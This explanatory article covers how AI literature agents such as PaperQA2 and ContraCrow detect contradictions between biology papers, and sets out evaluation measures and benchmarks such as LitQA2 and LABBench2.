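# Automated detection of contradictions between biology papers by AI literature agents

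## What counts as a contradiction between biology papers

Automated contradiction detection uses software to identify published findings that conflict with each other. Much of the work concerns biology and medicine, where no reader can keep up with the literature. The 2022 release of PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical papers, contained 33.4 million abstracts (Vladika and Matthes, 2024, *Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification*). Early programs compared sentences that researchers had already picked out. Some newer AI systems, including PaperQA2 and ContraCrow from the non-profit research organisation FutureHouse, search the papers themselves.

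Such a system usually checks a claim, which is one testable, general statement of a finding from a paper. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) introduced both FutureHouse systems in *Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge*. They gave their human graders this example of a good claim: "Cells expressing ARG1 are more likely to undergo apoptosis" (ARG1 is a gene, and apoptosis is a form of cell death). "Cells in cluster 1 had higher expression of ARG1" is not a good claim, because "cluster 1" has no meaning outside the original study.

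### Direct contradiction and contextual divergence

Suppose one paper reports that a drug raises the level of a protein and another reports that the same drug lowers it. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026) opens with this case and points out that the reports conflict only if the experiments are comparable. If both teams gave the same dose to the same strain of mouse and measured the protein in the liver a day later with the same test, the claims form a direct contradiction, meaning they cannot both be true under the same conditions. If one team measured the protein in the liver after an hour and the other measured it in muscle after a week, the drug may well have both effects. This is called contextual divergence, where two claims seem to conflict but can both be true because dose, tissue, population, method or another condition differs.

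Two findings can appear to contradict each other when the cell type is left out. *Context-based resolution of semantic conflicts in biological pathways* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of two proteins, TAK1 and TAB1. In mouse connective-tissue cells, the pair switches on a signalling pathway that protects the cell from dying, but in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, TAK1 binds TAB1 and stops it from switching on the same pathway.

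The same team tried to count how often this happens. Their program extracted statements of the form "A increases B" or "A decreases B" from 13.2 million PubMed abstracts and added a hand-checked database of pathways. Of 810,073 interactions, 19.4% had statements in both directions. When the program compared only statements that shared the same organ, cell type, disease and drug, up to 86% of the conflicts disappeared. That is probably an upper limit on the share explained by differences in context. Sorting statements into smaller groups removes some conflicts even if the labels are irrelevant, because a statement alone in its group has nothing to conflict with. Some of the original conflicts were also the program's reading errors. In the hand-checked database alone, fewer than 1% of interactions conflicted.

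In *Towards a characterization of apparent contradictions in the biomedical literature*, Rosemblat, Fiszman and colleagues (2019) manually checked 2,236 pairs of statements that software had marked as opposed, such as one saying that a treatment relieves a disease and another saying that it causes the disease. They judged only 58 pairs (2.6%) to be even apparent contradictions, and differences such as species or dosage explained most of those. A raw count of opposing statements is therefore a poor guide to how often biologists' results conflict.

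Sometimes findings conflict because one is broader than the other. In *SciFact-Open*, a test collection by Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2022), most of the evidence refutes the claim that drinking alcohol lowers cancer risk, but one abstract suggests that it may lower the risk of thyroid cancer. Of the 81 claims for which the team had at least two relevant abstracts, 16 had evidence on both sides, often because of similar differences in breadth.

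Researchers differ on how strictly to define "contradiction". In logic, two statements contradict each other if they cannot both be true. Alamri and Stevenson (2016), in *A corpus of potentially contradictory research claims from cardiovascular research abstracts*, require only that the statements be unlikely to be true at the same time, because scientists hedge so much that strict logical inconsistency is rare. They also define each contradiction in relation to a specific question. For example, one abstract in their corpus finds no major role for fish in preventing heart failure, while another finds less heart failure among older adults who eat tuna or baked fish, but not fried fish. The two abstracts conflict about tuna but agree about fried fish.

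### Detection, explanation and adjudication

"Finding contradictions" can refer to three separate tasks. Detection means noticing that a claim is contradicted somewhere in the literature. Explanation means working out why the findings differ. Adjudication means deciding which of two conflicting findings the evidence supports better. With the invented drug, detection is complete once the two papers have been identified as conflicting. Explaining the difference requires reading both methods sections and spotting that one team used ten times the dose. Adjudicating requires weighing sample sizes, controls and later attempts to repeat the work.

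A system can detect a contradiction, explain it, or judge which paper is sounder without being able to do the other two. A crude program that matches "raises" against "lowers" will detect many conflicts without any understanding of dose. *BioDivergence* (2026), a framework for testing models on biomedical abstracts, treats explanation as a separate task because a model can correctly label two claims as conflicting and still be wrong about why they differ. A system that reliably picks the sounder of two papers may also be unable to find conflicting pairs in the first place.

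Most published results concern detection. Skarlinski's team told its graders to judge claims and evidence only in relation to each other, not for truth or quality. The team also warns that a contradicted claim is not necessarily wrong. For example, ContraCrow flagged a claim that a protein called GBP occurs only in the fluid interior of human fibroblasts. Later papers found proteins of that family in other parts of the cell too, but the older observation may still hold under the conditions of its own experiment.

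Counting the papers on each side is a weak way to adjudicate a contradiction. Yoon and colleagues found that in 94% of the conflicts that remained after sorting by context, the smaller side still held at least a quarter of the statements. This figure somewhat exaggerates the balance, because the smaller side of any conflict with fewer than five statements must hold at least a quarter of them. Properly resolving a conflict can be slow, as in the twenty-year dispute over aspirin that Alamri and Stevenson describe. One team reported in the 1970s that aspirin helped prevent heart attacks, two other studies found little or no benefit, and the first team then reported a benefit again. The dispute ended in the narrower claim that aspirin lowers the risk of non-fatal heart attacks, with its effect on stroke and other problems still unclear.

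### Language models and literature agents

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, which lets it answer questions and follow written instructions. On its own, it answers from what it learned in training and sometimes produces confident claims that no source supports. Retrieval-augmented generation reduces this problem by searching a collection of documents and giving the model the most relevant passages to write its answer from.

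In the simplest version, the search runs once, in a fixed order. A literature agent is instead a language model that chooses how to search and read scientific papers before it answers. For the invented drug, it might search for the drug's name, find too few useful papers, and try an older name for the protein before replying.

### Measures of success

In a hypothetical example with invented counts, experts sort 1,000 claims by whether the literature contradicts them, and a system then flags the claims it classifies as contradicted.

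| | Contradicted | Not contradicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Detection precision is the share of flagged contradictions that are real, here 80 of 170, or 47%. Sensitivity, which computer scientists usually call recall, is the share of real contradictions that the system flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of uncontradicted claims that the system wrongly flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Many papers also report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, which is 59% here.

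Detection precision depends heavily on how common contradictions are in the test. A system that flags 80% of contradicted claims and 10% of uncontradicted ones has a precision of 47% when 100 of 1,000 claims are contradicted, because it flags 80 real contradictions and 90 false ones. When 500 of the 1,000 are contradicted, the same system flags 400 real contradictions and 50 false ones, and its precision rises to 89%. A precision figure from an evenly split test therefore doesn't carry over to ordinary papers, where most claims may well be uncontradicted.

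Many systems give each claim a score and let the user choose the threshold above which a claim counts as contradicted. A strict threshold might catch 50 of the 100 real contradictions and wrongly flag 18 of the other 900 claims. A lax one might catch 95 and wrongly flag 360. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen contradicted claim scores higher than a randomly chosen uncontradicted one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The area depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statement is right. A system can have an excellent ROC curve even if only half of the claims it calls contradicted with "95% certainty" really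 are.

Question benchmarks test whether a system can find a known answer in the literature. They need different measures because the system may decline to answer. Suppose a system is given 100 questions, declines 25, and gets 60 of the other 75 right. Its answer precision, the share of attempted questions answered correctly, is 80%. Its answer accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, is 60%. Declining questions that look hard can raise precision but lower accuracy.

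The word "precision" alone is ambiguous in this literature. Skarlinski and colleagues use it for the share of attempted questions answered correctly, the share of flagged contradictions that are real, and the share of cited statements that their citations support. A high value on one of these measures is not evidence of a high value on another.

### From supplied sentences to the whole literature

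Alamri and Stevenson's cardiovascular corpus was an early attempt to give researchers real conflicting claims to work on. They looked for systematic reviews, which gather and appraise all the studies on one medical question, and chose those whose summary charts showed studies with conflicting results. A medically trained annotator turned each review into a yes-or-no question. Two other annotators picked the sentence in each abstract that answered the question and marked it yes or no. They agreed on the answer 97% of the time. The corpus holds 259 abstracts from 24 reviews. It excludes another 16 reviews whose charts suggested a conflict but whose abstracts contained no opposing claims. Two claims count as potentially contradictory if they answer the same question differently. The corpus leaves context aside because Alamri and Stevenson thought this was necessary to keep the problem tractable.

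*Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced SciFact, which added a search step. Annotators wrote 1,409 claims based on sentences that cite other papers, and a system had to find abstracts that support or refute each claim in a fixed set of 5,183. Most of the refuted claims are artificial. Papers normally cite work that supports them, so an expert wrote negated versions of existing claims. No claim in the set has both supporting and refuting evidence. The team labelled each pair of claim and abstract separately and gave no overall verdict on a claim, which they thought would take a systematic review by a team of experts. Even in this small collection, the F1 score of the team's own program fell from about 75 when it was given the right abstracts to about 47 when it had to find them.

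In *Detecting Contradictory COVID-19 Drug Efficacy Claims from Biomedical Literature* (2023), Sosa, Suresh and colleagues had nurses and a biomedical researcher label pairs of claims about seven COVID-19 treatments as agreeing, contradicting or neutral. Their guidelines used "strict contradiction" for pairs in which the drugs and context matched, and "contradiction" for pairs in which the context was only similar. The team merged these two labels for training. The final test contained only 21 contradictions, of which the best model found 12 (57%).

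The model's results for the drug remdesivir show the effect of merging the labels. A trial with 233 participants reported no significant drop in the amount of virus in patients' airways, and the model flagged claims in 19 other papers as contradicting this. Those papers included a study of how tightly the drug binds a viral enzyme, an experiment on rhesus macaques and a trial with 1,064 hospital patients. The flags are useful for taking stock of the evidence, which is how Sosa and colleagues intended the model to be used, though it does not assess study quality. But a drug can bind its target and help monkeys without changing the viral load in patients, so at least some of these flags mark contextual divergence.

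In all three projects, the system either received the sentences to compare or searched a collection that the researchers had fixed beforehand. Checking one claim against the whole literature is harder, and others had worked on it before FutureHouse did. *The Choice of Knowledge Base in Automated Claim Checking* (2021) used a collection of 77 million scientific abstracts. Vladika and Matthes searched 20.6 million PubMed abstracts and scored 77 on SciFact claims, compared with 83 when the evidence was supplied. Two things made their task easier. The claims came from papers in PubMed, and the system only had to return "supported" or "refuted". The system also made the familiar mistake about context. For the question of whether regular vitamin C prevents colds, it retrieved a sentence about the length and severity of colds and returned "supported", although medical experts had answered no.

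Skarlinski and colleagues describe their work as new because it combines an unrestricted literature search with evaluation by human experts instead of a benchmark. Experts can read the contradictions that a system flags and decide how many are real, which gives its detection precision. Its true sensitivity over the open literature remains unknown, because nobody can read millions of papers to count the contradictions it missed. Even with 500,000 abstracts, Wadden and colleagues had to limit their labelling to the pairs that four existing programs rated most likely to be relevant, and treat everything else as irrelevant.

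## How PaperQA2 and ContraCrow look for contradictions

PaperQA2 is a general literature agent that answers questions with citations to papers. ContraCrow is built on PaperQA2. It breaks a paper into claims and instructs PaperQA2 to look for contradictions to each one. The contradictions ContraCrow can find therefore depend mostly on how PaperQA2 searches for and reads papers.

One language model, the agent, runs the process by choosing one of four tools at each step: paper search, evidence gathering, citation traversal or answer writing. In the 2024 experiments, the agent was always OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Its instructions were to answer once it had at least five pieces of evidence from several sources, or had tried a few times.

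Skarlinski and colleagues ran ablations, which remove or change one part of a system at a time to measure how much it matters. They used LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice questions, most of which can be answered only from the main text of one particular paper. A search for contradictions has no single target paper, so the ablations are good evidence about how PaperQA2 retrieves information but only indirect evidence about ContraCrow.

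### From keyword search to ranked passages

The agent first writes a keyword query, with an optional range of years, and sends it to services such as Semantic Scholar, an index of scientific papers. The search returns 12 candidates by default. PaperQA2 reads those whose full text is in FutureHouse's collection or available through open-access or partner links, and skips the rest. If the only paper that contradicts a claim is behind a paywall and FutureHouse has no access to it, the system will miss the contradiction.

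The agent can search again if its first search finds little. In *Journey to superhuman performance on scientific tasks*, Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) describe a question about the shape of one amino acid in a protein called mSandy2. The agent's first query used almost every technical term from the question and found one paper with two useful passages. A broader query then found two more papers and four relevant passages. The best runs averaged 1.26 searches per question, so most questions took one search.

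Forcing PaperQA2 to use its tools in a fixed order significantly lowered answer accuracy but barely changed answer precision. The freedom to search again seems to help PaperQA2 answer more questions without making its answers more reliable. The fixed-order version also had no citation traversal, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

PaperQA2 next cuts each paper into passages, typically of about 9,000 characters. Neighbouring passages overlap by 750 characters so that a sentence at a boundary is not lost. An embedding model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system does the same with the query and keeps the 30 passages whose lists are closest to the query's.

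The choice of embedding model and PDF extraction program made little difference to whether PaperQA2 found the key passage in a paper. The team tested several embedding models and two extraction programs on 95 questions for which PaperQA2 had already found the right paper, and every combination put the key passage in the top 20 more than 95% of the time. Better PDF extraction did not raise LitQA2 scores either, but LitQA2 questions come from running text and figure captions, not tables. The developers found that good extraction was important for reading tables when they built WikiCrow, a PaperQA2-based system that writes encyclopedia articles about genes. Many of the numbers that could contradict a biology claim are in tables, so LitQA2 may understate the value of good extraction for ContraCrow.

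### Summaries with a relevance score

A language model then reads each of the 30 passages separately, alongside the query. It writes a short summary of the relevant parts and scores their relevance out of 10. PaperQA2 re-sorts the summaries by score and passes the top 15 to the final step. Summaries are on average 5.6 times shorter than their passages, so the system can consider far more text than if it put whole passages into one prompt.

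Removing the summarization step lowered PaperQA2's accuracy significantly. When a weak model, either GPT-3.5 Turbo or Meta's Llama 3 (70B), wrote the summaries, PaperQA2 did worse than with no summaries at all. Accuracy rose significantly as the number of passages summarized increased from one to 10, then rose slowly between 10 and 30. Summarization is the most expensive part of the system because every extra passage requires another call to the model.

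Passing on fifteen summaries gave the highest precision, and passing on five gave the highest accuracy. The team had expected the opposite, reasoning that more summaries would raise accuracy by making the key fact more likely to be included, but lower precision by adding distractions.

Summarising also makes answers less accurate, because the model that writes the answer never sees the original passage. In February 2024 the developers checked 40 gene articles from an earlier version of WikiCrow and found nine errors, six of which came from confusing one gene with another between the summary and the answer. They fixed most of this by attaching the gene's name to each summary, and outside graders later found the same confusion in only 2 of 171 statements. Contradiction detection has a similar problem, because the final model cannot tell a direct contradiction from a contextual divergence if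 a summary leaves out the dose or the cell type.

### Following citations

Keyword search misses papers that use different words for the same thing. PaperQA2's fourth tool looks for these papers through citations. It starts from all papers with a summary that scored 8 or more for relevance, then collects the papers they cite and the papers that cite them. This can produce hundreds of candidates, so the tool keeps only those connected to several of the starting papers.

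The rule has two settings. The first is the overlap fraction, which is one third by default. The tool multiplies this fraction by the number of starting papers and rounds up to get the minimum number of them a candidate must be linked to. The second setting caps the result at 12 papers. Skarlinski and colleagues give an example with six starting papers, which cite 463 others between them. A reference must appear in at least two of the six to qualify.

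| Starting papers that cite the reference | References found | References kept |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 29 | 6 |
| 1 | 428 | 0 |

The tool takes the most widely shared references first. The top two rows fill six of the 12 places. All 29 references in the third row pass the threshold, but only six places remain, so the tool takes the six with the most citations. With an overlap fraction of two fifths, the threshold would be 2.4, rounded up to three, and only the six references in the top two rows would pass.

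Traversals rarely start from as many as six papers, however. In the team's runs, 45% started from one paper and about three quarters from three or fewer. One third of three is one, so with three or fewer starting papers the threshold removes nothing, and the choice depends on the ordering and the cap. With one starting paper, every candidate has the same overlap, so the tool takes the most cited.

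Citation traversal helped PaperQA2 find the right source paper more often, a statistically significant improvement. Accuracy also rose, but that increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The tool could be more useful for finding contradictions than these results suggest, because a paper that disputes an earlier finding will often cite it. But the tool favors heavily cited papers, so it is less likely to find recent or obscure ones, and a paper that overturns an old claim may well be recent and obscure.

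When the agent judges that it has enough evidence, a model writes the answer from the selected summaries. It is instructed to use only those summaries, cite them sentence by sentence, and reply that it cannot answer if they are insufficient. On LitQA2, PaperQA2 drew on about 14.5 papers per question.

### How ContraCrow uses PaperQA2

ContraCrow first extracts claims from a paper. It splits the text into pieces of up to 5,000 characters that don't cross section boundaries. It gives each piece to GPT-4 Turbo, along with the titles of the paper and section, and the model lists candidate claims. A second call to GPT-4 Turbo scores each candidate out of 10 for quality and for how well it generalises beyond the study, and ContraCrow keeps those that score 8 or more. Users can also skip this stage by supplying a claim themselves.

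PaperQA2 then receives each remaining claim separately, with a prompt to look for contradictions anywhere in the literature. For this stage, the team used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and passages of 7,000 characters. The output is a written explanation with citations and one of 11 verbal grades, which the software converts to a number from 0 to 10.

A grade of 5 means "lack of evidence", and lower grades mean the literature agrees with the claim. The higher grades are "possibly a contradiction" (6), "nuanced contradiction" (7), "contradiction" (8), "strong contradiction" (9) and "explicit contradiction" (10). The team counted grades of 8 or higher as contradictions. Their instructions to human graders list only ten labels, apparently because one is missing on the agreement side, but this does not affect the threshold.

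The scale measures how strongly the evidence conflicts with the claim, but it has no separate grade for contextual divergence. If two papers disagree because one used a higher dose, the model might label the disagreement "nuanced" and grade it 7, which does not count as a contradiction, or overlook the dose and grade it 8, which does. A low or middling grade is also weak evidence that a claim is uncontradicted. Under its general instruction about when to stop, the agent could stop after finding five passages that support a claim and miss a sixth that contradicts it.

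Rodriques (2024) presents the grades in the launch announcement, *PaperQA2*, as a way to remove trivial contradictions. The hope was that the rest would suggest new hypotheses and experiments.

The team ran ContraCrow on 93 biology papers picked at random from FutureHouse's collection. It extracted about 35 claims per paper, more than 3,000 in total, and flagged 6.85% of them. Almost all the flagged claims scored 8 or 9, and only 0.19% of all claims scored 10. The average was 2.34 flagged claims per paper, with wide variation between papers. The number of separate disagreements is probably lower, because two claims from the same paper can restate one finding. Human experts later agreed with 70% of a sample of the flags.

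### One claim followed through: LEF1 and colorectal cancer

LEF1 is a protein that helps switch other genes on and off. In 2010 Kriegl and colleagues stained samples of colorectal tumours to see which contained it, and reported that patients whose tumours had more LEF1 tended to live longer. This claim names the protein, the disease and the outcome, and it makes sense to someone who has not read the paper. ContraCrow's filter is designed to keep claims like this.

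PaperQA2 searched for evidence against the 2010 claim and found a 2011 study by Lin and colleagues. They had also stained arrays of tumour samples, and found that high LEF1 was associated with shorter survival and with spread to the liver. ContraCrow flagged the 2010 claim as contradicted. Skarlinski and colleagues cite three further papers in support of the 2011 result. One links high LEF1 to poor outcomes in patients. Another provides evidence from laboratory experiments instead, reporting that reducing LEF1 held back colon cancer.

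The example shows why it helps to read more than titles. Kriegl and colleagues called their paper *LEF-1 and TCF4 expression correlate inversely with survival in colorectal cancer*. (TCF4 is a related protein.) A program that matched titles could easily misclassify the paper as linking LEF1 to shorter survival, and so as consistent with the later work.

This looks like a successful detection. The two studies concern the same protein, disease and outcome, and they used similar methods. It is less clear that they directly contradict each other, because the patients may have differed in stage or treatment, and the two teams may have set different cutoffs between "high" and "low" LEF1. Settling that would require comparing the studies in detail, but ContraCrow's grade does not depend on such a comparison.

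### Signs of quality, but no verdict

PaperQA2 receives some information about the quality of its sources. According to FutureHouse's *PaperQA2 achieves SOTA performance on RAG-QA Arena's science benchmark*, the prompt for every summary includes the paper's citation count and an estimate of the journal's quality. The released software also checks whether a paper has been retracted, according to its current documentation, Edison Scientific's *PaperQA2*. In the documentation's example, the software reports that an article has 243 citations and comes from a leading peer-reviewed journal in its field.

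These are crude signals. Citation counts favour older papers and do not reflect sample size, controls or whether anyone has repeated the work. A retraction check catches only the few papers that journals have formally withdrawn. More importantly, ContraCrow reports only that a claim conflicts with other evidence, and how strongly, not which side is right. In the LEF1 case, it does not weigh the 2010 study against the later ones.

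Skarlinski and colleagues use a claim about GBP (guanylate-binding protein) in human fibroblasts to show that a contradicted claim isn't necessarily wrong. The claim comes from a 1985 paper on purifying the protein, and ContraCrow contradicted it using papers from 2005 onwards. One of those papers reports that a human GBP moves to the Golgi apparatus, where cells sort and package proteins, only with the help of another factor that the immune signal interferon-gamma induces. Another reports that cells secrete the protein and that patients with bacterial meningitis have more of it in the fluid around the brain.

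The word "only" makes the 1985 claim easy to contradict, because a single observation elsewhere is enough. But the claim was about fibroblasts, and some of the later evidence comes from other cells or conditions.

### Cost and scale

Skarlinski and colleagues put the cost of PaperQA2 at $1 to $3 per query. ContraCrow makes one query per claim, so checking a paper with 35 claims would cost very roughly $35 to $105. That is cheap compared with an expert's time, but checking a whole literature would be expensive.

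In the talk *Automating Literature Research*, White (2025), one of the project's two supervisors, projected that FutureHouse's system could check 6.3 million papers a year for contradictions if it ran at ten times its rate at the time, which was 25 tasks a minute. That is more than the roughly 5 million papers that White estimates are published annually. The faster rate would allow about 21 queries per paper, fewer than the 35 claims that ContraCrow found per paper on average. At 2024 prices, the queries alone would cost between $130 million and $390 million a year, though model prices have changed a good deal since. These throughput figures don't show how many of the flags would be correct.

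### The released software and later versions

FutureHouse released PaperQA2's core code, but the public version differs from the one behind the published results. It lacks citation traversal, and it did not originally include the team's structured PDF extraction. The biggest difference is that outside users must supply their own PDFs, because FutureHouse cannot share its licences and data services. Edison Scientific includes a ready-made "contracrow" setting that checks a claim the user enters. If the user supplies 200 papers, for example, it checks whether any of them contradicts the claim. It therefore searches a fixed collection, as the earlier projects did, rather than the open literature.

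The 2024 paper says that the released code should be enough to reproduce its results. But according to the documentation, users' results may differ from the published ones because some tools are missing and access to papers is restricted.

The software has changed considerably since 2024. By December 2025 it could read figures, tables, equations and papers in languages other than English, and the model that writes the summaries could look at the images attached to a passage. The default models now come from OpenAI's GPT-6 family. By default, the software now summarises 10 passages, down from 30 in the 2024 experiments, and passes on 5 summaries, down from 15. The ablations suggest that summarising fewer passages only slightly reduces accuracy on questions with one known answer. Nobody has published an equivalent test for contradictions, where a passage from a dissenting paper might well rank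 twentieth and so no longer be summarised.

*Introducing PaperQA3* (White, Braza and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger revision from February 2026 that can draw on figures and tables from more than 150 million papers and patents. PaperQA2's agent worked within a fairly rigid loop, whereas the new agent can open documents, inspect passages and decide when to look at a figure and when to finish. The developers considered the old restrictions unnecessary because newer models handle long, complicated sequences of tool calls much better.

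PaperQA3 also gives the model more information about its sources, including whether a paper has been retracted and whether its journal is predatory, meaning that it charges authors to publish with little or no review. White and colleagues say this counters a tendency in language models to treat whatever is in their sources as true, but the announcement does not test the effect separately. It reports accuracy gains of 15% to 45% over PaperQA2 on a group of question benchmarks. It gives no new results for contradiction detection, so the published figures for ContraCrow still describe a system built on 2024 models.

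## Question benchmarks with one known answer: LitQA2 and LitQA3

Most published scores for literature agents come from question benchmarks, where every question has one answer that its writer already knows. FutureHouse wrote one such benchmark, LitQA2, and used it to guide the design of PaperQA2. In 2024 PaperQA2 beat a group of biologists on one of LitQA2's two main measures, which is the basis for the word "superhuman" in its paper's title. Newer systems have done better on harder versions of the test. These results are good evidence that agents can find a fact deep inside a paper, but much weaker evidence about how agents handle papers that disagree, because the question writers tried to avoid disputed facts.

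### What LitQA2 asks

FutureHouse staff and paid experts wrote LitQA2's 248 multiple-choice questions. They looked for obscure intermediate findings in papers published in the previous 36 months. A question could not be answerable from the title and abstract, and it had to require some reasoning beyond matching its words to a sentence in the paper.

The question about the shape of an amino acid in mSandy2 is a real example. An invented question in the same style shows how the format works:

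> By how much did deleting the gene *abc1* lengthen the life of yeast cells grown in the cold?
>
> A. 8%
> B. 19%
> C. 34%
> D. 52%
> E. Insufficient information to answer this question

The abstract of this imaginary paper might report only that the deletion "extends lifespan", while the 19% figure appears once, in the results. The 34% might belong to a different gene in the same paper, so a system that found the right paper but read the wrong paragraph would choose C. Every question has an option like E, which is the correct answer to a few deliberately unanswerable questions. Choosing it on any other question counts as declining to answer.

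The question writers tested some draft questions with ChatGPT and Google Scholar to make sure they weren't too easy. Skarlinski and colleagues then removed any question that a person or an existing AI system could answer from a source other than the intended paper. This let them check whether PaperQA2 had found that paper as well as whether it had chosen the right multiple-choice answer.

LITQA2 is one of eight parts of LAB-Bench, a set of 2,457 questions about practical research tasks. FutureHouse's launch announcement, *LAB-Bench*, explains that the questions are multiple choice because the developers did not trust models to grade free-text answers. It also warns that a model can beat chance by ruling out unlikely options. PaperQA2 sometimes picked the right answer without the intended paper because another source eliminated the wrong options or made it confident enough to guess.

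### PaperQA2 against nine biologists

The human comparison group was nine people who had or were studying for a PhD in biology or a related science. They had about a week for each quiz and could use any search tool or journal available through their institution. Skarlinski and colleagues asked them not to use AI tools but could not enforce this.

PaperQA2 averaged 85.2% answer precision and 66.0% answer accuracy over three runs. The biologists averaged 73.8% and 67.7%. These averages imply roughly the following results per 100 questions.

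| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperQA2 | 66 | 12 | 22 |
| Biologists | 68 | 24 | 8 |

The biologists got about as many questions right as PaperQA2 but gave twice as many wrong answers. The difference in precision (the share of attempted questions answered correctly) was statistically significant (p = 0.0036), but the difference in accuracy (the share of all questions answered correctly) was not (p = 0.66). "Superhuman" is therefore a fair description only of PaperQA2's precision.

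A system can have high precision but low overall accuracy if it skips many questions. The original PaperQA's precision on LitQA2 was 76.5%, slightly above the biologists' average, but it attempted fewer than half of the questions, so it got only 36.7% of the full set right.

The way the biologists were paid may have widened the gap. They received $3 to $6 per question for completing a quiz, plus a bonus for each correct answer that grew with their overall score. Wrong answers cost them nothing, so on most questions they had a financial reason to guess rather than decline. PaperQA2's instructions favored declining when the evidence was thin. If the biologists had declined another 14 of every 100 questions, to match PaperQA2, and 11 of those 14 answers would have been wrong, their precision would have been about 83%. Nobody knows whether they could have identified their weak answers that well,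 but a fairer test would have given both sides the same reason to decline.

The human sample is also small. The nine people gave 266 answers to 248 questions, so at least 230 questions had only one human answer. That is enough for a rough average, though their scores varied a good deal (the standard deviation for precision was 9.6 percentage points), but too little to show which questions people found hard or how often two biologists would have agreed. FutureHouse assigned the questions, so people probably often worked outside their specialism. A specialist in each topic might have done better.

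### The leak and the newer questions

When Skarlinski and colleagues ran a third round of human quizzes, several people scored above 90% on sets of questions where the earlier average had been 66.3%. Some of the first 147 questions had been available on GitHub. Other websites had copied them, and an ordinary Google search brought up the answers. The team discarded the third-round responses to all 147 questions.

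The leak probably did not help PaperQA2, which does not search Google. If anyone in the first two rounds had come across a leaked answer, the human score would have risen and PaperQA2's lead would have looked smaller. Leaks are a more serious problem for later systems that search the open web. White and colleagues warn that many benchmark questions, including some of their own, are now available and discussed online.

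FutureHouse also checked for overfitting, which happens when developers tune a system so closely to one set of questions that it does worse on others. It wrote the last 101 questions after finishing most of the engineering on PaperQA2, then compared the system's results on the old and new questions using three language models.

| Model | Accuracy, first 147 | Accuracy, later 101 | Precision, first 147 | Precision, later 101 |
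|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.4% | 63.7% | 91.3% | 81.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59.0% | 54.5% | 93.9% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.8% | 59.4% | 93.2% | 83.0% |

Skarlinski and colleagues conclude from the accuracy figures that PaperQA2 was not overfitted. Accuracy did hold up, but precision fell by about ten percentage points with every model. The system had become worse at declining to answer when it should. With GPT-4 Turbo, wrong answers rose from about 6 per 100 questions to about 14, while the number of right answers hardly changed.

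Tuning on the first set could explain this, and so could wrong options that are more tempting in the second. Chance may also have contributed. PaperQA2 attempted only about 80 of the new questions, so its 81.8% precision has a margin of error of roughly eight or nine points. The three models all answered the same questions, so their agreement does not rule out chance.

The fall matters because the "superhuman" result depends on precision. On the newer questions, which are the fairer test, PaperQA2's lead over the biologists' overall average shrinks from about 11 points to 8. The lower end of the margin of error for PaperQA2's score is close to the human average. Skarlinski and colleagues do not give a separate human score for the newer questions, which may also have been harder for people.

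### LitQA2 without the answer options

A team at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) and several universities used LitQA2 questions without the answer options to test a search tool. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) describes the tool, which lets an AI agent ask a question in ordinary language and get back relevant sentences from Europe PMC, a large free index of life-science papers. The team chose 91 questions whose source papers it could download in full from Europe PMC. A system had to write its own answer or decline, and GPT-4o graded the response against the known answer and, where available, the key passage from the paper.

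The team gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the same questions with three kinds of access to information.

| Access | Attempted | Answer precision | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 100% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Web search | 92.3% | 76.2% | 70.3% |
| EMBL's search tool | 95.6% | 82.6% | 78.9% |

The first row shows that LitQA2 still tests retrieval. A 2026 model could recall or guess only about one answer in six, and it never declined to answer. With web search it got 70.3% right, a strong result for questions without answer options. However, the questions were about two years old and some had leaked, so a web search might have found an answer without finding the paper. EMBL's tool searches only Europe PMC but scored higher than the model with web search.

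The tool's lead over web search is about eight questions out of 91, so it could partly be luck. The questions also favoured the tool, because the EMBL team chose only those whose source papers were in the collection it searched. They did this to test the quality of the search separately from the size of the collection. The 78.9% is not directly comparable with PaperQA2's 66.0% in 2024, because PaperQA2 had answer options to help it but no guarantee that it could open the paper it needed.

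### LitQA3 and the rest of LABBench2

*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) introduced a successor to LitQA2 called LitQA3. Its 168 questions all require a written answer. Most are new, and the rest are reworded from LitQA2, so some may be based on questions that leaked. Most of the team that built the test works at Edison Scientific, the company that now develops the PaperQA agent.

LitQA3 is part of LABBench2, the successor to LAB-Bench. LABBench2 has 1,912 tasks covering scientific literature, databases, laboratory protocols, DNA and protein sequences, and the planning of cloning experiments. Across the task types that appear in both benchmarks, the models tested were 26 to 46 percentage points less accurate on LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench.

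OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro has the best LitQA3 score on the developers' leaderboard, Edison Scientific's *LABBench2*, with 143 of the 168 questions correct (85.1%). The leaderboard was last updated in March 2026, according to Edison Scientific's *Edison Advances*, so the score is several model generations old and current models may well do better. The leaderboard also shows that success depends heavily on where the fact is.

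| Subtest | Where the answer is | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| TrialQA | Record of a clinical trial | 93.3% |
| PatentQA | Patent | 90.9% |
| LitQA3 | Full text of a paper | 85.1% |
| TableQA2 | Table in a paper | 70.0% |
| DbQA2 | Scientific database | 45.3% |
| FigQA2 | Figure in a paper | 42.6% |
| SuppQA2 | Supplementary files of a paper | 36.8% |

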